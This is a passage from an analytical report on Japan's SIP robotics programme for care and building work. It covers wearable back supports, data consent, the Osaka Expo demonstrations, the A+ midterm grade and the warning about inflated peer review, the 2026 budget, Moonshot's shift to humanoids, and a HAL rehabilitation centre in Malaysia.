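### Back supports for care workers

Sankai's most concrete proposal at the meeting was that ministries recommend wearable back supports for care work. He said that almost 80% of care workers have chronic back pain and that Japan has no regulation to prevent it. He said that European rules require either two people, or one person with a lift, to move someone between a bed and a wheelchair, and that lifts are bulky and take time to fetch. He added that Hampshire in England had assessed wearable supports and used them so that one carer could do the work alone.

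He compared the supports to motorcycle helmets, seat belts and safety shoes. People found these hot or annoying and often didn't use them until the rules changed, after which wearing them became normal. An official recommendation, or a ministerial order, could do the same for back supports.

Japan's health ministry has guidelines on preventing back pain at work, revised in 2013. They tell care employers to use lifts for people who need full assistance and, in principle, not to make staff lift them by hand. The ministry could add wearable supports to these guidelines without a new law, but the guidelines don't bind employers. A duty to wear the supports, like the duty to wear a helmet, would require a change to the binding regulations on workplace safety.

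Either step should be based on evidence that the supports prevent injury. A good trial would randomly assign care homes to use supports, lifts or their usual methods, and compare back pain, injuries and sick leave over about a year. Sankai offered no such results at the meeting. The HAL trial behind his 36% figure measured how fast older people walked, so it doesn't show whether the supports protect carers' backs. Tokyu Construction planned to collect sensor data from assist suits on building sites in fiscal 2025. That data could show whether the suits reduce strain, but lifting a resident is different from lifting materials.

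The comparison with seat belts is also weaker than it seems. A back support takes longer to put on than a seat belt and may get in the way of other tasks. Seat belts have no obvious substitute, but back supports compete with lifts, which take the weight off the carer altogether. A second carer shares the load and can also steady the resident if they slip, which a support worn by the first carer can't do. If care homes used the devices to save on staff, as the Hampshire example suggests they might, residents could be less safe.

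Sankai's company makes a version of HAL worn around the waist and hips, and a recommendation from the health ministry could increase its sales considerably. The idea may still be sound, because back pain is a serious problem in care work. But people with no stake in the company should assess the evidence, and any recommendation should specify what a device must achieve so that competing products can qualify.

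### Consent to the use of data

The programme's data policy requires permission to use personal data to come from the individual, not from an organisation such as a care home. Anyone seeking permission must explain the purpose and value of using the data. The Cabinet Office also wants secure connections and encryption. It expected the planned association to help coordinate the details, so this work is also affected if the association hasn't started.

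The policy is sensible, but it is difficult to apply to robots that move around. At the June 2025 meeting, Sankai described a robot as a moving sensor that gathers more data the more it moves, so developers needn't ask people to hand over their data. In care homes, robots could collect information on their night rounds. Shared cloud data would quickly give any robot information about the person in front of it. A resident might agree to this for her own care, but visitors and other residents would also have to agree if the robot recorded them. Someone with dementia may not be able to give informed consent. The published policy has no procedure for either case.

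Sankai also said that the team could collect data from Europe, America and Asia, and that it had found a way to bring data out of Europe despite the restrictions there. He didn't explain how, but European law allows such transfers under certain conditions, and the European Commission recognised Japan's data protection as adequate in 2019. People's consent would still mean little unless they knew that their data might go abroad.

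### What people think of the robots

The Cabinet Office expects resistance because people worry about privacy, carers and families may feel uneasy about machines, and many people don't know what robots can do for them. Friendly design may help. The plan mentions the cat-shaped robots that serve food in restaurants, whose appeal to customers has probably helped them spread.

HESTA Okura studied acceptance of the reception and cleaning robots it had installed at a resort hotel. It also commissioned Hosei University's regional research centre to study their effects from social and engineering perspectives. The researchers interviewed people at HIS, a travel group known for its robot hotels, and ran an online survey. They wrote a report and presented the work at an academic conference, and HESTA Okura's project featured in a symposium at Hosei in December 2024. The Cabinet Office's account doesn't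 give the findings or the number of participants, so it doesn't show whether guests liked the robots or whether staff saved time.

Pasona studied people who work with robots by interviewing users in its trials and observing them at work (ethnography). It also analysed cleaning and care work, and visited Noto, a region hit by an earthquake in 2024, to study disaster work.

The ten points Pasona drew from the trials cover introducing, using and maintaining a robot. The Cabinet Office has published only two of them, on managing expectations and adjusting the machine to its surroundings. Both are plausible. On expectations, for example, someone who expects a cleaning robot to reach every corner will be disappointed by one that cleans the middle of the floor well. But Pasona describes the trials as tests on a small number of cases, and both machines came from CYBERDYNE, so the points are best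 treated as a checklist to test elsewhere. Pasona planned further tests and a training programme from fiscal 2025.

Other evidence of acceptance is weaker. Panasonic reported that it had confirmed social acceptance of its mobile base by presenting it at a robot fair in Yokohama and in a press release, but visitors to a robot fair are probably already interested in robots. Fujita Health University plans to open its experimental living space to the public, which could reach a wider group. The results would be more informative if the team also recorded why some people would rather not have a robot at home.

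## The Expo, the midterm evaluation and the second half (April 2025 to December 2026)

### Robots at the Osaka Expo

The programme showed its robots to the public at Expo 2025 in Osaka, which ran from 13 April to 13 October. In June, Sankai told the Governing Board that the teams had been giving demonstrations there under the SIP name since April, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. He described CYBERDYNE and Pasona as partners in this work and said the robots included technology from several other teams. One example was master-remote control in which the machine does some of the tasks itself. Other examples, such as playing or studying with someone far away, were further from use.

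Sankai had also suggested to Pasona that it could one day supply robots the way it supplies temporary staff. He said the company was startled at first but then took up the idea.

In its June 2025 plan, the Cabinet Office treated the Expo as a mock test site where CYBERDYNE could check, maintain and improve working machines. Six months in public is a reasonable test because an exhibit has to start every morning and cope with noise and crowds, while a laboratory robot may only have to work for an afternoon with its designers beside it. Visitors' first reactions are also useful.

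Even a faultless Expo exhibit can't test the programme's targets, which are about hours saved and independence gained. Nobody there has a round of residents to finish, so an exhibit can't show whether a robot saves a care worker time. Visitors are mostly well enough to travel, they see a robot for a few minutes, and the exhibitors choose the tasks. The most useful record would be a log of running hours, breakdowns and the times staff had to step in, but Sankai gave the board no such figures in June.

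NEDO lists a further Expo exhibit on 10 October, a symposium on 30 October, the opening of a "human-collaborative robotics house" on 22 December, and a display of cybernics technology in a robot showroom from 19 February 2026. The house is probably the most useful for testing, since robots can be tried there around the doorways and furniture of an ordinary home.

### From five uses to two outcomes

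In 2025 the programme grouped its use cases into two intended outcomes to make it easier to plan adoption from the user's point of view. The first, support for independence and health, combines care with daily life at home. It covers devices that improve people's physical abilities, help for carers, and health monitoring for older people and children. The second, support for work in buildings and facilities, combines carrying and cleaning with inspection and manual tasks. It covers offices, hospitals, care homes and sterile rooms.

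Sankai's grouping left out the fifth use case, help in disasters. The June 2025 plan keeps it, with its own targets, but ranks it last. The teams building complete systems must still support evacuation. Because Sankai planned to present the two outcomes to the user reviewers, disaster support probably got less scrutiny than the rest. Some of the work may continue through SIP's separate disaster programme, which he named as a partner.

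After the regrouping, it was still unclear who would pay for the robots. At the June meeting, board member Sato pointed to a line in Sankai's slides about keen companies taking on economic risk, and said it suggested there was still no route to a real industry. He thought economic logic applied much less to the programme's fields than to factory robots.

In his opening presentation, Sankai had said that the programme counts a cut in social costs as equivalent to a profit. He told Sato that he wanted to start with uses where people cannot do without the technology, as in medicine, and with jobs that humans cannot do at all, because robots struggle to compete with low-paid workers. Starting there is sensible, but savings in care costs go mainly to the government, insurers and families. The robot's maker earns nothing from those savings unless one of them pays for the machine.

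### How the midterm evaluation worked

The evaluation covered all 14 SIP programmes in their third year. It had five steps, which the Cabinet Office set out in its report of 26 February 2026.

1. In the peer review, outside experts assessed each programme's technology and business plans.
2. In the user review, outside reviewers judged from a user's position whether the plans for adoption were sound.
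3. At the stage gate, reviewers used both sets of results to decide whether each research theme should continue in fiscal 2026.
4. An evaluation committee set up by the Governing Board graded each programme as a whole.
5. The committee took the grades to the board for comment and approval.

The managing agencies organised the first three steps and nominated the reviewers, whom the board then appointed (Cabinet Office, *SIP第３期 ピアレビュー委員、ユーザーレビュー委員及びステージゲート委員の選定等について*, 2025). NEDO manages the robotics programme, so it nominated that programme's reviewers.

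Under the stage gate's basic rule, a project with no identified user or no route to adoption should in principle stop. Reviewers could also concentrate themes, merge them or move them to other funding. The food programme, for example, sent its food-analysis work to BRIDGE, a separate Cabinet Office fund. Themes that did poorly in the reviews needed a plan for catching up.

The robotics programme had eleven projects in June 2025 and ten by May 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of changes. The summary does not name the missing project or give a reason. One project could have failed the stage gate, or the University of Tsukuba's two projects, which have the same leader, could have merged.

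AIST's theme stopped developing the common data connection after its system for controlling several makers' robots was ready in March 2026. All the remaining teams are now supposed to work together to put the connection into use. The rest of AIST's theme, including the capacitor, appears to have continued.

### An A+ with a warning

The robotics programme received an A+. The committee published only the grades, so the score could be anywhere from 128 to 143 out of 160.

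| Grade | Points out of 160 | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| S | 144 or more | 1 |
| A+ | 128–143 | 4 |
| A | 96–127 | 9 |
| A− | 64–95 | 0 |
| B | 32–63 | 0 |
| C | Below 32 | 0 |

The S grade went to the ocean security programme, and the other A+ grades went to health care, the circular economy and new materials. The A+ puts robotics in the top five, but no programme received less than an A.

The committee praised the aim of using robots in care and offices as the workforce shrinks, and found progress both in the programme overall and in its parts. It also accepted that the technology was at a high readiness level, although the programme had rated itself at only 2 to 3 in November 2024 and was aiming for 3 to 4 by the stage gate. The committee may have been thinking of established products such as HAL.

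Its first criticism was that adoption now depended on policy. It asked the team to report, as they came up, the specific problems that keep Japan's robot industry from competing internationally. Its examples were patents, supply chains, insurance law and training. The criticism is consistent with the slow progress of the programme's own rule-making bodies.

The committee also asked the programme to revise its research plan and team to respond more strongly to AI robotics, given developments in the technology and the market worldwide. This was the most far-reaching request, because it implied that the 2023 plan had fallen behind. Third, the committee asked for more work with other SIP programmes, many of which need robots and could provide places to test them.

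The committee's last criticism was that the peer reviewers' scores were high compared with those of other programmes because they reflected expectations. It wanted reviewers to debate the scores properly, using the plan and the results. In its general remarks, the committee also said that hopes for the project or its director had influenced the scores in several peer reviews. Robotics is the only programme whose individual assessment includes this warning.

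The committee had said the same thing a year earlier, so NEDO and its reviewers had time to respond. The 2026 report does not give the previous year's grade, so it does not show whether the A+ was an improvement.

The warning makes the A+ less informative, because the peer review was one of the committee's main sources. The committee knew about the problem and may have allowed for it, but didn't say whether it had. If the programme scored 130, a correction of three points would have lowered its grade to an A. The A+ is reasonable evidence that the committee considered the work important and broadly on schedule, but weak evidence that the robotics programme achieved more than the nine programmes with an A.

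Some SIP participants also had doubts about the process. Officials surveyed 166 participants for the Cabinet Office's review of the whole scheme, *SIP第3期 制度中間評価報告* (2026). Between 40% and 50% leaned towards calling the user review inappropriate, and about 30% said the same of the stage gate. One respondent complained that teams had to produce many documents after less than two years of actual research, which overloaded them and still gave the reviewers too little information. The robotics projects were in a similar position, since the first contracts date from December 2023.

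The review proposed replacing yearly grading with progress checks and advice, and making the midterm evaluation the point when a programme's direction and budget could change substantially. It also stressed that the readiness levels are not meant for grading.

### The 2026 plan and budget

The programme revised its plan soon after the evaluation. The promotion committee approved a draft in April 2026, and the changes went to the Governing Board in a meeting held by circulation from 28 May to 4 June, according to the Cabinet Office's *ガバニングボード（第166回） 議事要旨* (2026).

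The main change was a new central theme, "HCPS Cybernics with Physical AI". Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the real world through machines such as robots. The term was already prominent in Japanese policy, and the government's AI robotics strategy of March 2026 begins with the arrival of the "physical AI era". The programme also updated its comparison with foreign work on robotics and AI, which dated from January 2023 in the previous edition.

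This only partly meets the evaluators' request. The summary of changes describes a new emphasis and updated details for all ten projects, but lists no new AI project. For the management team and peer reviewers, it lists only updated posts and affiliations. The individual projects may have taken on more AI work, as CYBERDYNE's did when it added the robot "psychologist". Shared training data, or robots that learn tasks their makers did not program, would be evidence of a real shift toward AI.

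CYBERDYNE uses the same phrase, "HCPS Cybernics with Physical AI", for its own core technology. The shared name makes it harder to tell the public programme's results from the company's. The review of the whole scheme calls for examining how SIP's third phase has managed conflicts of interest, including the work of a third-party committee on the subject. It also proposes limiting directors to five years, with one renewal.

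For fiscal 2026 the board gave the programme 1.324 billion yen, the third-smallest allocation in the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2026). Thirteen programmes shared 30.4 billion yen, and ocean security received more than five times as much as robotics. The list does not include the materials programme, which the evaluators had said could now continue independently.

The robotics figure is about 18% higher than the 1.125 billion yen the research themes received in fiscal 2024. The two may not be directly comparable, because the newer figure could include NEDO's running costs. Without a figure for fiscal 2025, it is also unclear whether the A+ brought the programme more money.

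### Moonshot's turn to humanoids

Moonshot, a second government scheme, was changing direction more sharply. It funds research towards goals for 2050, and its Goal 3 is to develop robots that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people. In November 2025 the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation redirected Goal 3 towards general-purpose humanoid robots. Developers in the United States and China were already connecting generative AI to humanoids and testing them in factories and warehouses.

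Kuniyoshi (2026) sets out the new programme, which he directs, in *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*. By 2030 the programme aims to have a prototype that can complete a series of tasks in a particular workplace, with some human help, and is good enough to attract private investors. In July 2026 he reported 14 new projects, chosen from 53 applicants. Over five years, three large projects receive 3 billion yen each and four specialised ones 1 billion each, while seven smaller ones receive 100 million each over three years. This comes to about 2.8 billion yen a year at first, roughly twice the SIP programme's budget.

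Several of the projects overlap with SIP's work. Tetsuya Ogata's team at Waseda University aims to have a humanoid change an adult's nappy by 2030, which involves turning, cleaning and dressing the person. Natsue Yoshimura's team at the Institute of Science Tokyo is studying how a robot could use biological signals to determine how much physical help feels comfortable, an approach close to the thinking behind HAL.

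The SIP programme adapts lifts, doors and corridors so that fairly simple robots can use them, whereas Moonshot's supporters argue that a human-shaped robot could use homes and tools as they are, because these already suit the human body. SIP's approach can work sooner, but somebody has to pay to adapt each building. A capable humanoid would avoid that cost, but Kuniyoshi's market survey found no humanoids made or shipped for medical or care work in 2025. Care homes are more likely to get useful help from simpler machines, at least for the next few years.

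Sankai gave his own comparison of SIP and Moonshot in June 2025, before Moonshot changed course, when board member Hatano asked how the two might work together. He said that practical adoption had little place in Moonshot because seven of its eight project managers at the time were university staff, whose job is to teach and publish. He added that each manager ran a separate project, so a piece needed for the final result could be missing. He also doubted that goals set in 2020 for 2050 would hold.

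He said that all the teams in SIP have to produce one result together, but the director can't choose the teams. He compared himself to a chef who must cook a French meal with Chinese ingredients, and called SIP the hardest to run of the Cabinet Office programmes he had worked in. He suggested that Moonshot researchers join SIP's projects under a single management.

Later events partly support him. The council replaced Moonshot's target for 2030 but kept the goal for 2050. All 14 new project leaders are at universities, while companies led seven of SIP's eleven consortia in 2025. But Kuniyoshi says most of the seven larger projects already work with companies that can provide test sites, and he plans to combine projects as they develop. His list of related schemes to work with does not include SIP's robotics programme.

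### Malaysia and the ten-site target

The programme aims for at least ten sites in Japan and abroad by around fiscal 2027, but neither the February 2026 evaluation nor the May summary of changes gives the number so far. The showroom and the robotics house are mainly for display, and the resort hotel that HESTA Okura equipped uses existing products.

The largest overseas candidate is a rehabilitation centre in Ipoh, Malaysia, built by PERKESO, the country's social security organisation. In June 2025 Sankai told the board to expect an opening ceremony that October, with dignitaries from more than 60 countries, but the ceremony took place on 16 June 2026. The centre had begun trial operations in July 2025 and had treated more than 1,000 people by the opening, according to WBOC's *Sultan Nazrin Shah PERKESO Rehabilitation Centre Opens, Anchoring Malaysia’s National Rehabilitation Strategy*, a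 press release.

CYBERDYNE's *Malaysia’s “PERKESO National Neuro-Robotics and Cybernics Rehabilitation Centre” Officially Opens* (2026) reports that the centre has 65 HAL units, including versions for the legs, single joints and the lower back. They are for people with neurological disorders and workers injured in accidents. The centre can take up to 700 patients at a time and about 3,000 a year. Across Malaysia, 15 facilities use 182 HAL units.

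There is no sign that SIP paid for any of this. PERKESO first adopted HAL in 2018 and announced the centre in 2022, before SIP's third phase began. PERKESO developed the site itself, and CYBERDYNE lists a contract with PERKESO for the equipment. In the company's account of the opening, SIP appears only in the list of Sankai's posts. NEDO still reported his attendance in the programme's news on 5 November 2026, describing him as Program Director.

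The centre could still become a real SIP site. Sankai told the board that he wanted to introduce the programme's technologies there and train specialists with Malaysia, which had announced plans for two more such centres within five years. Ueyama, a Cabinet Office adviser, had the impression that Malaysia would rather do some of the work itself, and asked who would own the resulting patents. Sankai wanted an arrangement that benefited both countries, with Japan taking the lead.

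The programme should count Ipoh towards its ten sites only for a system that SIP helped to develop, because patients in Malaysia were already receiving HAL treatment five years before the first SIP contracts.
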